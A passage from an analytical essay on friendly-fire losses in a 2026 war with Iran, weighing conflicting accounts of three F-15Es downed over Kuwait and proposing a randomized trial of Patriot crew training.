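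But Iran was investigating its own forces, and much of its account is hard to check. A Canadian government forensic team, which had no access to the crew, found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. It considered Iran's explanation incomplete and held senior officials responsible too, partly because they had kept the airspace open. Neither inquiry seems to have published the crew's training records, so it is unclear whether the crew had never learned the procedures or had learned them but failed to follow them under pressure.

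### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Air-defence crews may not have caused the largest friendly-fire loss of the war with Iran. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, local time, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

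Many readers took this to mean ground-based missiles, but within a day people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Hornet had fired three missiles.

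Later accounts still disagree:

| Account | Who fired |
|---|---|
| Air Force Times, May | A Kuwaiti F/A-18, stated as fact |
| Janes, June | A single Kuwaiti F/A-18, but "uncorroborated" |
| Congressional Research Service, October | Friendly fire, with no shooter named |
| Defense Daily opinion article | Kuwaiti air-defence operators |

Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) mentions no doubt about the cause, but Binnie (2026) still saw some a month later in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*. Binnie's article for Janes, a defence publisher, also reports that Iranian pilots claimed their low-level raid on an American base had caused the confusion. They said this on Iranian state television with their faces hidden, so the claim deserves little weight. Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and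 Missile Defense*, describes operators on the ground misreading a cluttered radar picture, which fits the first statement better than the later reporting. No final investigation report seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A fighter pilot's error is the more likely explanation, but the evidence for it comes mostly from unnamed sources.

The fratricide rate depends heavily on who shot down the three F-15Es. Kuwait reported intercepting 178 ballistic missiles in the first days of the war. If its ground crews also shot down the jets, their fratricide rate would be 1.7% counting each jet separately, or 0.6% if one decision led to all three losses. If a fighter pilot was responsible, the ground crews' rate for this incident was zero. None of these figures measures American training, because Kuwaiti forces shot down the jets.

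If the pilot did make the mistake, the case also undermines the idea that fratricide comes mainly from automation. The former pilot said a pilot in that position should query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, fly close enough to identify it by eye. A Patriot operator cannot make the visual check.

Another loss on 4 December 2026 shows why the cause matters. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had wrongly targeted the F-16. It was unclear whether anything had hit the jet before the pilot ejected. This is probably a fratricide, but no air-defence crew seems to have committed it. The Pentagon has also decided to replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to Arab News' *US Defense Department replaces 'friendly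 fire' with 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). On its face, the new term could also cover an attack on an airliner or the wrong building, so researchers who want to count fratricides will have to read each case instead of relying on the label.

### A study that could isolate training

The Army could test the effect of training in an experiment that randomly assigned Patriot crews to coached practice with unfamiliar faults or to the same number of hours of ordinary drills. Both groups would use the same software, IFF and firing rules. They would then fight the same simulated battles, which would include friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled and enemy missiles that looked unusual. Some of the faults would be new to both groups.

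Evaluators who did not know which training a crew had received would count the friendly aircraft each crew fired on and the hostile missiles it let through. A second test six months later would show whether any benefit lasted.

If ordinary crews wrongly fire on 20% of mislabelled friendly aircraft, the Army would need about 200 such cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 10%. At ten cases per crew, each group would need 20 crews, or about 38 if mistakes cluster moderately within crews, as they probably would. The Army's 15 battalions have at least 120 control-station crews if each battalion has four batteries and each battery has two crews. A trial with 76 crews would be large but possible, especially if the Army spread it over two years of certifications. Testing whole battalions would be harder because several batteries would need simulators that showed them the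 same aircraft at the same time.

The trial would measure mistakes in a simulator. To find out whether the benefit carried over to deployments, the Army could introduce the new training to battalions in random order. Every battery would record each time the software labelled a friendly aircraft as a threat and what the crew did next. Analysts would need to compare these records with flight logs, because crews cannot report mistakes they did not notice. If the software mislabelled friendly aircraft 200 times in a year and crews caught 150 of those errors, analysts could estimate the crews' success rate at 75%, give or take six percentage points, even if no friendly aircraft were shot down that year.

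The arrival of IBCS could spoil this comparison, because if a battalion received the new network and the new training in the same year, nobody could tell which had helped. The Army would have to draw lots for the training order separately for battalions with and without IBCS, and compare each battalion only with others using the same equipment.
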